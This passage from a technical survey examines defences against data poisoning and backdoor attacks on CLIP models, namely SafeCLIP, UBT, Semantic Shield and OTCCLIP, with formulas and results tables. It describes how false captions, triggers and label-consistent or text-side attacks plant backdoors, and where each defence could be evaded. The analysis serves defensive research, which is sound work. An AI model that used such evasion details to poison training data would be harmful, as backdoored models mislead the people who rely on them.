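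SafeCLIP's average equals plain CLIP's, which seems odd because about 40% of its pairs are still in the risky set at the end. The preprint attributes this to the growing safe set and the augmentation. The earlier RoCLIP experiments support the role of augmentation, which alone raised linear-probe accuracy by more than ten points. SafeCLIP's unimodal training on the risky images should also help the image encoder. These gains may offset a real loss from the missing image-text pairs. A fair test would give plain CLIP the same augmentation.

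### How much poison gets past the first split

The ICML version measures what the two warm-up steps contribute by counting the poisoned pairs that end up in the first safe set.

| Unimodal epochs | Slow image-text epochs | Share of poisoned pairs in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% |

Without the slow image-text epoch, the split works no better than picking pairs at random, which would let in about a tenth of the poison because the safe set holds about a tenth of the data. The preprint found the same with a different cutoff, as the top 30% of pairs held 27.5% of the poison when that epoch was skipped. A second slow epoch is nearly as bad as none, because the model starts to learn the false pairs. The right amount of image-text training therefore falls within a narrow range, at least when counted in whole epochs.

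The learning rate for that epoch matters less. When Yang and colleagues raised it tenfold, to 0.00005, targeted attacks still succeeded 0% of the time on CC1M, MSCOCO and Visual Genome.

Lowering the mixture's threshold enlarges the safe set but admits more poison. The initial poisoning rate in this test was 0.05%.

| Threshold | CC1M, size of safe set | CC1M, poison | MSCOCO, size of safe set | MSCOCO, poison |
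|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 11.4% | 0.000375% | 10.3% | 0.0025% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 0.00313% | 42.3% | 0.0113% |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.00625% | 62.7% | 0.0213% |

With a threshold of 0.95, the Visual Genome safe set was almost empty. Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 after many experiments in which they knew which pairs were poisoned. A real defender doesn't know that and so can't check the threshold the same way, although it helps that 0.9 worked on four quite different datasets.

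The poison rates are per attacked image. In the preprint, a rate of 0.05% meant 500 false captions for each of the 16 images, or 8,000 poisoned pairs in a million. On CC3M, the poison left after the first split was 0.000606% per attack. That is about 3 pairs per image if the percentage refers to the safe set, and about 18 if it refers to the whole dataset. Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with only three pairs. The first split therefore can't alone explain why all 16 attacks failed, so the later stages must also have helped.

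### The cost of the extra stages

A unimodal epoch and an epoch of mixed training each take about as long as a CLIP epoch. Fitting the mixture, which happens once, takes 0.35 of a CLIP epoch. Each update of the two sets takes 0.1 of an epoch, because SafeCLIP recomputes similarities only for the 30% of pairs that ranked highest in the previous epoch. Yang and colleagues report a total increase in training time of 29.84%, which fits a run of 32 epochs with these additions: five epochs for the unimodal warm-up, one for the slow epoch, 0.35 for the mixture and 3.2 for the updates. With a single unimodal epoch, the increase falls to 17.34%, which is still more than RoCLIP adds.

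### Clean pairs that stay in the risky set

SafeCLIP treats false captions the same as ones that are vague, poetic or about something rare, because all of them can have low similarity to their images. The jellyfish pair in the example eventually entered the safe set. "The day we moved in" may never enter it, but losing that pair would probably do little harm. Losing most of the pairs for a rare species would matter more, because the model could learn what the animal looks like but not its name.

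Yang and colleagues address this by training SafeCLIP for longer on CC1M, for 64 epochs, by which time the safe set held 80% of the data. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 9.87% to 12.6% on ImageNet, from 39.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 10.41% to 14.4% on CIFAR-100. Attack success stayed at 0% for both the targeted and the BadNet attack. More safe data and more epochs together therefore improve the model. The comparison with plain CLIP is less useful, because the preprint gives the same 9.6% on ImageNet for 32-epoch runs.

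None of this shows which clean pairs remain in the risky set. Trained on CC3M, SafeCLIP gained most over plain CLIP in zero-shot classification on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, and lost a little on ImageNet, Food101 and a set of 37 pet breeds. This would be expected if pairs with specific or unusual names tend to enter the safe set late. But SafeCLIP did slightly better than plain CLIP at naming 102 kinds of flower, so the pattern is weak. *BadCLIP++* (2026) later reported clean accuracy of only about 15% to 20% under SafeCLIP.

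### Whether an early mistake grows

Once a poisoned pair enters the safe set, the CLIP loss pulls its image and caption together. This raises their similarity, so the pair is more likely to stay in the set at the next ranking. But the clean pairs keep pulling the cat photograph towards cat captions. With only a few poisoned pairs in the set, the clean pairs should have the stronger effect, and the poisoned pair should drop out again.

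In the preprint's main test of this, small errors shrank instead of growing. The share of poison in the data that received the CLIP loss fell from 0.08% before the warm-up to 0.018% after it, then gradually to zero as training continued. The result at 64 epochs also suggests that errors did not grow, because the attacks still failed even though the safe set could by then hold most of the data.

Other experiments show that the defence depends on growing the safe set slowly. In the preprint's test on 100,000 pairs, with 30 false captions for each of 16 images, growing the safe set by 5% per epoch instead of 1% raised targeted attack success by 37.5 percentage points, or six more of the 16 images. Removing the unimodal loss on the risky set raised success from 0% to 12.5% on CC1M, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. Keeping that loss but removing the pool of nearest neighbours raised it to 12.5% on CC1M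 and 25% on the other two. These last differences are two to four images, so their sizes are uncertain, but attack success rose on every dataset.

### Poisoned pairs that look well matched

SafeCLIP splits the data on the assumption that poisoned images don't match their captions. The label-consistent attack violates that assumption because its captions are correct. Yang and colleagues considered a variant aimed at the unimodal training, where triggered images of one class might cluster around the trigger. They argued that the trigger makes these images unlike the rest of their class, so they wouldn't match their captions closely after the slow epoch. They also argued that the pool and the augmentation would keep the images from clustering.

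They tested this on CC1M at poisoning rates of up to 0.15%. After the warm-up, 94.5% of the triggered images were in the risky set, and the attack success rate with a linear probe was 0%. But in the threshold test on the same dataset, the risky set held 88.6% of all pairs, so random assignment would have caught nearly as many triggered images. At the highest poisoning rate, the remaining 5.5% would be about 80 triggered pairs in the safe set, more than the 75 with which Bansal and colleagues backdoored a CC3M model using a patch and false captions. The attack may have failed because correct captions teach the trigger more slowly, or because augmentation weakened it. Either could also explain SafeCLIP's success against the label-consistent attack in the main table.

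Attackers can also start from the text. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that its attack, which selects and rewrites captions so that their background details suit the target class, gets past SafeCLIP, RoCLIP and CleanCLIP. Other harmful pairs were not planted by an attacker. Huang and colleagues found birthday-cake pictures of this kind in CC3M, the dataset on which Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP. If the caption these pictures share fits the cake, a split by image-caption similarity is unlikely to exclude them.

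### Heavier poisoning

More poison makes even badly matched pairs harder to separate from clean ones. On CC1M, doubling the poisoning rate for the targeted attack to 0.1% let one of the 16 attacks succeed. BadNet's success rate stayed at 0% on CC1M at the same poisoning rate, and on MSCOCO even at 0.5%. But according to the ICML version's appendix, the warm-up could no longer separate most poisoned pairs from clean ones at 0.5%.

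Dataset size may explain the difference. A rate of 0.5% is about 400 triggered pairs on MSCOCO, fewer than the 500 (0.05%) that SafeCLIP handled on CC1M. The same rate on CC1M would be 5,000 pairs. As with the attacks themselves, the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share. If so, SafeCLIP's limit of 0.05% would be too high for a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs, where it would allow hundreds of thousands of false captions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small set of clean pairs would let SafeCLIP withstand much heavier poisoning, but they report no experiment on this. Needing such a set would also remove SafeCLIP's main practical advantage over CleanCLIP.

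## 2024, overfitting and unlearning suspected samples

UBT (Unlearn Backdoor Threats) appeared five months after SafeCLIP, which tries to keep a model from learning false pairs. Like CleanCLIP, UBT repairs a model that has already learned them, but it uses the suspect data instead of a separate clean set. The defender has a backdoored CLIP model and the dataset that poisoned it, finds a few of the poisoned pairs, and uses them to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

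In March 2024, Liang, Liu and colleagues described the method in *Unlearning Backdoor Threats* and tested it on four attacks, comparing it only with CleanCLIP. A largely overlapping group published a longer account in September, *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024). They kept the procedure but specified how many pairs to select and lengthened the unlearning from three epochs to five. They also added a fifth attack, comparisons with ABL and RoCLIP, and tests of the method's separate parts.

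In both papers the defender runs a training platform and may inspect the data and the models. The defender doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, and can measure clean accuracy but not attack success.

### From half a million pairs to 71

UBT needs a clean pre-trained model, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Call its weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning it on the poisoned dataset $D$ gives the backdoored model, $\theta_{\text{bd}}$. The defence then runs as follows:

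1. Measure the similarity of every pair with the clean model. The lowest 1% become the suspected set $D_{\text{susp}}$, and the rest form $D_{\text{normal}}$.
2. Copy the backdoored model and overfit the copy to the suspected pairs, which strengthens the backdoor.
3. Measure the suspected pairs again with the overfitted copy, and select those with the highest similarity.
4. Return to the original backdoored model and make it unlearn the selected pairs.

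With $S_\theta(I,T)$ for the similarity of image $I$ and caption $T$ in a model with weights $\theta$, the overfitting step minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{susp}}|}\sum_{(I,T)\in D_{\text{susp}}}\big[S_\theta(I,T)-1\big]^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{normal}})
$$

The squared term pulls each suspected image and its caption together until their similarity reaches 1. The March preprint printed $+1$ in place of $-1$, which would have driven them apart; Liang and colleagues corrected the sign in the version for a workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The selection from the overfitted copy is

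$$
D_{\text{top}} = \{(I,T)\in D_{\text{susp}} : \operatorname{rank}(S_{\theta_{\text{over}}}(I,T)) \le k\}, \qquad k=\sqrt{0.01\,|D|}
$$

where rank 1 is the highest similarity. For 500,000 pairs, UBT marks 5,000 as suspected and selects 71. The table follows four pairs through both rankings, with invented similarities.

| Image and caption | Similarity, clean model | Suspected? | Similarity, overfitted copy | Selected? |
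|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, "a dog running on a beach" | 0.31 | no | not measured | no |
| Child on a porch, "the day we moved in" | 0.11 | yes | 0.76 | no |
| Cat with trigger, "a photo of a banana" | 0.09 | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| Banana with trigger, "a photo of a banana" | 0.30 | no | not measured | no |

UBT is designed for cases like the cat. It never flags the triggered banana, which comes from a label-consistent attack, as suspicious because the banana's caption is correct.

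### Why overfitting separates the pairs

The squared term can't separate poisoned pairs from clean ones by itself. It pushes a pair's similarity up with strength $2(1-S)$, which is greatest for the pairs that match worst. The backdoored model has already learned the poisoned pairs, so the worst matches in the suspected set are probably clean pairs with odd captions. The term therefore narrows the similarity gap between those pairs and the poisoned ones.

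An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this. With 1,000 BadNet pairs in the dataset, they first overfitted the copy to the suspected pairs alone. Similarity rose for both poisoned and clean pairs, and the two distributions stayed close. When they added the CLIP loss on the other 99% of the data, average similarity was about 0.94 for the poisoned pairs and 0.76 for the clean ones.

They attribute the gap to contrastive training, which pushes apart images and captions from different pairs. A more specific reason may be that ordinary data contradicts the odd captions but not the trigger. To match the child on the porch with "the day we moved in", the model has to distort features it also needs for other pictures of children and porches, and the CLIP loss penalizes that. If the suspected set contains all the poison, the trigger appears nowhere in the normal data, so no normal example counteracts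 its link to "banana".

### Whether the selection measures forgetting

*BadCLIP++* classes UBT as "forgetting-based detection", but UBT uses forgetting to repair the model, not to choose the pairs. To choose them, it ranks pairs by the similarity between image and caption, overfits the model, and ranks again by the same measure. Unlearning starts only after this selection is complete, so the selection doesn't depend on how fast the model forgets a pair. An appendix to the same paper describes the selection correctly.

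The selection is closer to ABL's choice of samples with low early loss. High similarity in the overfitted copy corresponds to low loss in ABL, but UBT also requires the pair to have low similarity in the clean model. This extra condition matters because many unpoisoned pairs are also easy to fit.

The CLIP adaptation of ABL in *BadCLIP++* replaces the original signal with image-text similarity and flags the 1% of pairs with the lowest scores. In effect, ABL on CLIP unlearns all the pairs that UBT would only mark as suspicious.

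### A caption, word by word

UBT is designed to unlearn only the part of an image-caption pair that carries the backdoor. Both encoders work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a caption and small squares in an image. The encoder used in UBT's experiments divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 squares. An attribution method scores how much each token contributes to the backdoored model's match between image and caption. UBT keeps the caption tokens that score above 0.1 and masks the others.

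In an example from Liu and colleagues, UBT shortens the caption "a young girl sitting beside baskets of fruit and eating a banana" to "baskets fruit banana". Suppose an attacker has paired the full caption with a photograph of a girl on a bench that has a trigger patch in one corner. The scores are invented, but they lead to the same shortened caption.

| Token | Score | In the masked copy | Effect of unlearning |
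|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | 0.62 | kept | moves away from the image |
| "fruit" | 0.24 | kept | moves away from the image |
| "baskets" | 0.15 | kept | moves away from the image |
| "young", "girl", "sitting" | 0.02 to 0.07 | masked | spared |
| The other words | under 0.05 | masked | spared |
| Image square with the patch | not scored | kept | moves away from the kept words |
| The 48 squares with the girl and the bench | not scored | kept | move away from the kept words |

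Masking therefore protects a word, and the model unlearns the words that remain. The photograph shows a girl sitting, so separating it from the words that describe her would damage correct knowledge. Separating it from "banana" does no such harm, even though this also separates the girl and the bench from that word, along with the patch.

UBT then pairs every selected image with every selected caption. With $M(T)$ for the masked version of caption $T$, the set to unlearn and its loss are

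$$
D_{\text{unlearn}} = (D_{\text{top}}\times D_{\text{top}}) \cup \{(I,M(T)) : (I,T)\in D_{\text{top}}\times D_{\text{top}}\}
$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{unlearn}}|}\sum_{(I,T)\in D_{\text{unlearn}}} S_\theta(I,T)
$$

The 71 selected pairs give 5,041 combinations with full captions and another 5,041 with masked captions. Because the full captions stay in the set, the photograph still moves away from "young girl sitting" in half of the examples, so masking reduces that side effect but doesn't prevent it.

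Combining the pairs also makes UBT more tolerant of mistakes in choosing the suspected pairs. Suppose 60 of the 71 are poisoned. Any triggered image with any banana caption is an example of the backdoor, so 3,600 of the 5,041 full-caption combinations help the model unlearn it. Only 11 join a clean image to its own caption. Most of the others join images and captions that didn't match anyway.

### Lowering similarity instead of raising loss

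Gradient ascent on the contrastive loss would also draw each image towards the other captions in its batch. UBT avoids this by lowering the similarity directly. Its loss also can't fall below −1, whereas gradient ascent can raise the contrastive loss much further.

However, the loss doesn't specify where a triggered image should end up. Both papers count only the triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, so their results can't rule out trigger shifting. They also don't show how well the repaired model recognises real bananas. If it stopped recognising them altogether, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

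### Results against five attacks

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained CLIP model for three epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M and 1,500 poisoned pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The target class was "banana". Besides BadNet, Blended and the SIG wave pattern, they tested SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, and TrojVQA, designed for models that answer questions about images. Each cell lists attack success, then clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the original model scored 62.69%.

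| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | RoCLIP | UBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 80.92% / 62.61% | 14.6% / 58.95% | 63.41% / 61.04% | 0.00% / 61.51% |
| Blended | 97.99% / 62.58% | 2.24% / 59.43% | 31.09% / 60.36% | 0.08% / 60.60% |
| SIG | 90.90% / 62.77% | 48.48% / 59.44% | 80.20% / 60.82% | 0.27% / 62.70% |
| SSBA | 66.22% / 62.77% | 15.53% / 58.90% | 40.05% / 60.61% | 4.33% / 62.20% |
| TrojVQA | 96.19% / 62.45% | not reported | not reported | 0.00% / 62.13% |

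UBT lowers accuracy by less than one point on average over the first four attacks, and CleanCLIP lowers it by about three and a half. CleanCLIP's drop in accuracy seems to come from the extra fine-tuning itself, because the same treatment lowered an unpoisoned model from 62.69% to 59.38%. UBT left that model at 62.69%, but only because it skipped the unlearning step. Liu and colleagues say the selected pairs should have higher and more tightly bunched similarities if a model is poisoned, and they use this to decide whether to unlearn.

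The comparison with RoCLIP is less fair, because RoCLIP is meant for pre-training and Liu and colleagues ran it in fine-tuning. They suggest that the higher poisoning rate also hurt it. Conversely, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* found that defences made for fine-tuning worked badly in pre-training.

UBT also outperformed CleanCLIP in other tests with BadNet. On six smaller image datasets, UBT left attack success at 0.02% or less, while CleanCLIP left 50.27% on CIFAR-10 and 91.01% on CIFAR-100. With UBT, accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, from 90.27% to 87.99%. In image-text retrieval, where the model searches for the caption or image that matches a query, attack success fell from 80.80% to 0.1% on one dataset and from 67.76% to 0.06% on another.

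Liu and colleagues also tested UBT with six different numbers of BadNet-poisoned pairs. Attack success without a defence ranged from 66.92% to 89.20%, and UBT reduced it to 0.08% or less in every case. When they varied the dataset size from 250,000 to a million pairs, attack success after UBT was at most 0.46%.

The method took 7,402 seconds to remove the backdoor, 2.6 times as long as the fine-tuning that had put it there. Most of that time probably goes into overfitting, which runs for five epochs over the whole dataset. CleanCLIP was slower, at 11,400 seconds.

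The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. *BadCLIP++* shares an author with both papers. It lists the same four figures, to two decimals, for UBT's attack success against BadNet, Blended, SIG and SSBA despite using a different image encoder, so it is not an independent replication.

### Selection matters more than masking

Liu and colleagues applied ABL to CLIP and unlearned all 5,000 suspected pairs. Attack success rose from 80.92% to 89.63% for BadNet and from 97.99% to 99.95% for Blended, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten points. The dataset contained 1,500 poisoned pairs, so at least 70% of the pairs ABL unlearned were clean. Masking their captions changed almost nothing, and BadNet's attack success was still 89.56%.

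This supports the second ranking, though other differences between the methods may have contributed to the result. ABL ran at a tenth of UBT's learning rate, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its continued training on the remaining data strengthened the backdoor. They could have isolated the effect of selection by applying UBT's unlearning step to all 5,000 pairs.

The token masking has much weaker support.

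| Unlearning | BadNet, attack success | BadNet, clean accuracy | Blended, attack success | Blended, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.01% | 61.29% | 0.16% | 60.81% |
| Image masking | 0.15% | 61.20% | 0.20% | 59.90% |
| Image and caption masking | 0.02% | 61.02% | 0.15% | 60.33% |
| Caption masking (UBT) | 0.00% | 61.51% | 0.08% | 60.56% |

Caption masking raised clean accuracy by 0.22 points for BadNet and lowered it by 0.25 for Blended. Both differences could be chance. The largest benefit in either paper is on SSBA, where Liang and colleagues reported 4.33% attack success without masking and 2.81% with it. The September paper reports 4.33% for UBT as a whole, so even this gain is uncertain.

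The poisoned captions may explain why masking had so little effect. Liu and colleagues built them from templates such as "a photo of a clean banana", which UBT shortens to "clean banana". Such a caption contains hardly any correct information for masking to protect. Masking might help more against an attacker who uses long captions from real photographs, but the experiments don't test this separately.

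### When the trigger isn't in a few tokens

The attribution method could find the patches that BadNet and TrojVQA add to images, but masking the rest of the image still didn't improve on plain unlearning. With Blended and SIG, the trigger covers the whole image, so no set of squares contains only the trigger. Liu and colleagues chose to mask captions for this reason.

Captions can pose the same problem. An attacker could describe a banana without naming it, as in "a yellow fruit, half peeled, on a breakfast table", spreading the target's meaning over most of the sentence. The method would then have to keep nearly every word or mask some that carry the backdoor. Masking would no longer serve its purpose, though the damage would be limited because UBT also unlearns the full captions.

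### When the selection misses

UBT deliberately strengthens the backdoor in an overfitted copy of the model, but uses that copy only to rank the pairs. The unlearning restarts from the original backdoored model, so the stronger backdoor doesn't reach the final one. The greater danger is that UBT selects clean pairs to unlearn, which would leave the backdoor in place and may damage the model.

This is most likely if the poisoned captions match their images. A label-consistent attack passes the clean model's ranking, and neither paper tests one. An attacker can also insert the target phrase into an image's accurate caption, as *BadCLIP++* does, which preserves more of the match between image and caption. If the suspected set contains no poison, the selected pairs could look like those from a clean model. The check that spares clean models would then lead the defender to leave a backdoored model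 unchanged.

The clean reference model is another strong assumption. Developers who fine-tune a public CLIP model already have one, but those who train from scratch on web data don't. The public model also has to be free of the same backdoor, or it will rate the poisoned pairs as good matches. In *InverTune*, a later defence for poisoned CLIP models, Sun, Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming too much about the attacker or needing too much clean data. UBT needs no clean pairs, but it does need a clean model and access to the poisoned dataset.

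Liu and colleagues also assume that an attacker plants more poisoned pairs than UBT selects. They reason that an attack with fewer pairs wouldn't succeed often enough to be worthwhile. On the 3 million pairs of CC3M, UBT would select 173, but Bansal and colleagues created a backdoor with 75, and Carlini and Terzis sometimes needed only three for a targeted attack. If 75 of the 173 pairs were poisoned, about a fifth of the full-caption combinations would join a triggered image to a caption for the target class, which might be enough to remove a backdoor. With three poisoned pairs, the share would be about 0.03%.

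Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that a small selection should be enough. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much a model's average loss on new data can exceed its loss on $n$ training examples:

$$
\mathbb{E}[L]-\mathbb{E}[\hat L] \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\Vert\,Q_0)+\log\frac{n+2}{\delta}}{2n-1}}
$$

Here $L$ is the loss on new data and $\hat L$ the loss on the training examples. $Q_0$ and $Q_D$ are distributions over models before and after training, KL measures how far apart they are, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Liu and colleagues argue that KL is small because a backdoored model differs little from one trained without the poison, so few examples are enough. They concede that the bound is too loose to determine how many, and chose their 1% by experiment. The theorem also assumes that the $n$ examples are drawn at random, but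 UBT picks the most extreme pairs in a ranking.

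## 2024 to 2025, matching image regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP assess a pair by comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. If a photograph shows a cat on a sofa and its caption is "a banana on a sofa", the two vectors can still be fairly similar, because half the caption is right. The comparison gives a single number, which doesn't show that "banana" matches nothing in the picture. UBT examines separate words, but only after it has chosen its pairs. Two later defences, Semantic Shield and OTCCLIP, compare parts of the image with parts of a text during training.

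Whole-image vectors also make rematching less precise. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe an image that an attacker captioned "a photo of dirty wool". Matching by whole-image vectors gave it the caption "white car driving on city road". Their method, OTCCLIP, chose "model returns to car after leaving gym", which they count as correct. Both captions remove the reference to wool, so in this case the better match improves accuracy more than security.

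### Turning a caption into visible details

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) breaks each caption into "knowledge elements", details that should be visible in the image. For a caption about a dog digging in the dirt, these include a sharp paw, a long tail and a fur coat. Many classes share such details. A trigger also covers a paw in one picture and grass in the next, so the model shouldn't form a stable link between the trigger and any one detail.

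The method works as follows:

1. Before training, give each caption to Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, with a prompt that asks for visual details and includes a few worked examples.
2. Generate 25 details and keep the five most similar to the image, according to encoders tuned on a small separate set of image-text pairs.
3. During training, compare the details with the image's patches, the small squares into which the image encoder divides a picture.
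4. Penalise the encoder for attending to patches that match none of the details, and give pairs with a poor overall match less weight in the contrastive loss.

In simplified notation, let $v_{ip}$ be the vector of patch $p$ in image $i$, and $k_q^c$ the vector of detail $q$ for category $c$. On data without category labels, each caption in the batch counts as its own category. The alignment and the weighted loss are

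$$
\omega_i^c = \max_q \sum_p \langle v_{ip}, k_q^c\rangle, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\,\ell_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \max_c \omega_i^c
$$

where $\ell_i$ is the contrastive loss on pair $i$. If the details come from "a photo of a banana", a photograph of a cat should match "yellow skin" and "curved shape" badly, and the pair should get a low weight. But the published formula takes the maximum over all categories. If the batch also contains an honest cat caption, the cat photograph matches that caption's details well, and the poisoned pair gets a high weight after all. The weighting works as described only if it uses the details of the pair's own caption.

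### Attacks on Semantic Shield

Ishmam and Thomas trained on MSCOCO and Flickr30k, a set of about 32,000 photographs with five captions each. They tested three backdoors at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 13 poisoned pairs on Flickr30k: a visible 16-by-16-pixel trigger, WaNet, and BPP, which makes a barely visible change to the whole image. They also tested an attack that needs no trigger and affects a whole class. For this, they paired dog photographs with boat captions and tested the model on dogs it hadn't seen.

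The researchers tested retrieval instead of zero-shot classification. The attack columns below give the share of attacked MSCOCO images for which the ten closest captions included one from the attacker's class. The last column shows how often ordinary image retrieval placed the right image in the first ten after the visible-trigger attack. The RoCLIP results come from the supplement to *Semantic Shield*. RoCLIP's code was not public at the time, so the researchers wrote their own version.

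| Training | Visible trigger | BPP | WaNet | Dogs as boats | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.43% | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 74.99% |
| ABL | 12.21% | 16.21% | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| CleanCLIP | 17.89% | 55.19% | 23.73% | 5.65% | not reported |
| RoCLIP | 1.94% | 0% | 0% | 7.65% | 58.74% |
| Semantic Shield | 1.57% | 0% | 0% | 2.54% | 74.22% |

On Flickr30k, Semantic Shield reduced the success rate of all three backdoors to 0%, while RoCLIP left it as high as 9.91%. Semantic Shield's main advantage over RoCLIP, like SafeCLIP's, is accuracy. But when an attack on Flickr30k targeted two classes at once, the share of images for which the model found a correct caption in its first ten fell from 68.14% without a defence to 62.12% with Semantic Shield.

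These tests are easier than training on web data from scratch. The image encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, so it could distinguish dogs from boats before training on any poisoned data. On MSCOCO, Vicuna also described the dataset's 80 object categories instead of individual captions. Web data has no such categories, and neither does Flickr30k, so Flickr30k is the more realistic test.

### Regions or weights?

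The parts of the method contribute unequally. With only a loss that aligns patches and details, the closest caption was still one of the attacker's for 9.0% of images with the visible trigger, 25.39% with BPP and 12.21% with WaNet. Adding the weights, but no control over attention, reduced these figures to 1.9%, 0.8% and 0.7%. The final version, which combines the weights with the attention penalty and drops the alignment loss, reduced them to 0.9%, 0% and 0%.

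Much of the protection therefore seems to come from training less on mismatched pairs, which is a gradual version of SafeCLIP's split into safe and risky sets. This would also explain the results for BPP and WaNet, which both alter the whole image and so leave the model no trigger-free region to attend to. A later defence, from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), uses regions after training instead. It covers parts of a test image in turn, looks for the part that changes the image's vector most when covered, and paints over it.

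### Optimal transport

OTCCLIP works without a language model. It scores a caption by how closely the image's patches can be matched with the caption's tokens, and it treats the matching as an optimal transport problem. In the classic version of that problem, several warehouses hold goods, several shops need them, and each route has a shipping price per unit. The task is to find the cheapest plan that empties every warehouse and supplies every shop.

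Here the patches are the warehouses and the tokens are the shops. With $n$ patches and $m$ tokens, each patch holds a weight of $1/n$ and each token has to receive $1/m$, so both sides add up to one. The price of moving weight from patch $u$ to token $v$ is $C_{uv} = 1 - S_{uv}$, where $S_{uv}$ is their similarity. Write $T_{uv}$ for the amount moved. The transport cost is

$$
M = \min_{T}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{m} T_{uv}\,C_{uv}
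\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\sum_{v} T_{uv} = \frac{1}{n},\quad \sum_{u} T_{uv} = \frac{1}{m},\quad T_{uv}\ge 0
$$

The first constraint requires every patch to distribute all its weight. The second requires every word to receive its full share, even if it matches nothing in the picture.

### Two patches and two words

Take an image with one patch showing a cat and one showing a sofa. The true caption has the tokens "cat" and "sofa", and the false one has "banana" and "sofa". Leaving out the small words and using invented similarities, the costs are:

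| Patch | True caption, "cat" | True caption, "sofa" | False caption, "banana" | False caption, "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sofa | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each patch holds 0.5 and each token needs 0.5. If the cat patch sends an amount $t$ to the first word, the constraints fix the rest of the plan. It sends $0.5 - t$ to "sofa", and the sofa patch sends $0.5 - t$ to the first word and $t$ to "sofa". The total costs are then

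$$
M_{\text{true}} = 0.8 - 1.4t, \qquad M_{\text{false}} = 0.85 - 0.7t
$$

Both are lowest at $t = 0.5$, which gives $M = 0.10$ for the true caption and $M = 0.50$ for the false one. OTCCLIP uses $1 - M$ as the matching score, so the true caption scores 0.90 and the false one 0.50.

Comparing averages gives a smaller gap between the true and false captions. Before any rescaling to length one, the inner product of the average patch vector and the average token vector equals the mean of the four similarities, which is 0.55 for the true caption and about 0.33 for the false one. Choosing $t = 0.25$, a plan in which every patch sends equal amounts to every word, gives the same result.

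Solving the problem exactly is slow, so OTCCLIP uses the Sinkhorn method. This adds a term that favours spread-out plans and then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of $T$ until their sums are right. The standard form is

$$
\min_T \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}C_{uv} - \varepsilon H(T), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\log T_{uv}
$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the cat patch sends about 80% of its weight to "cat" and the rest to "sofa", and the transport distances for the two captions are 0.24 and 0.62. A very large $\varepsilon$ spreads the weight evenly, so changing $\varepsilon$ moves the method between exact transport and plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues print the term as $+\lambda H(T)$ and write that a larger $\lambda$ brings the result closer to exact transport. Their description fits the standard form with $\varepsilon = 1/\lambda$, but not the plus sign they print.

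### Rematching and aligning

Like RoCLIP, OTCCLIP keeps a changing pool of recent captions, 10,000 in the main experiments. It computes the transport score between each image and every caption in the pool, and gives the image the caption with the highest score. It then trains with three losses:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}
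$$

The first is the ordinary contrastive loss on the whole-image and whole-caption vectors of the new pairs. The second is the transport cost between the patches of an image and the tokens of its new caption. Lowering it moves each patch towards the words it matches. The third applies transport separately within the image and within the caption. Zhang and colleagues added it because matching with words treats several tyres in one picture as identical, which loses relations such as which tyre is at the front right.

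They argue that the second loss limits the damage from a wrong match because transport gives less weight to dissimilar regions and words, but the worked example suggests otherwise. The derivative of $M$ with respect to a similarity $S_{uv}$ is $-T_{uv}$, so training pulls a patch and a word together in proportion to the weight between them. In the false caption, the cat patch and "banana" have a weight of 0.5, the same as the sofa patch and "sofa", so the constraint that exposes a wrong word during matching also makes the model learn from it afterwards.

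As printed, the third loss compares an image's patches with themselves, so exact transport would leave each patch in place, with a transport cost of zero. The loss has an effect only because of the spreading term, which mainly draws similar patches of the same image together.

The paper is also unclear about how often OTCCLIP replaces the captions. The main text describes rematching as happening throughout training, but the algorithm in the appendix rematches only in every second epoch. If training follows the appendix, the model trains on the attacker's captions in the other epochs, and the second loss pulls image patches towards the false words.

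### Accuracy compared with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder for 32 epochs on CC1M, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. The table shows clean accuracy after training on CC1M, averaged over ten test datasets.

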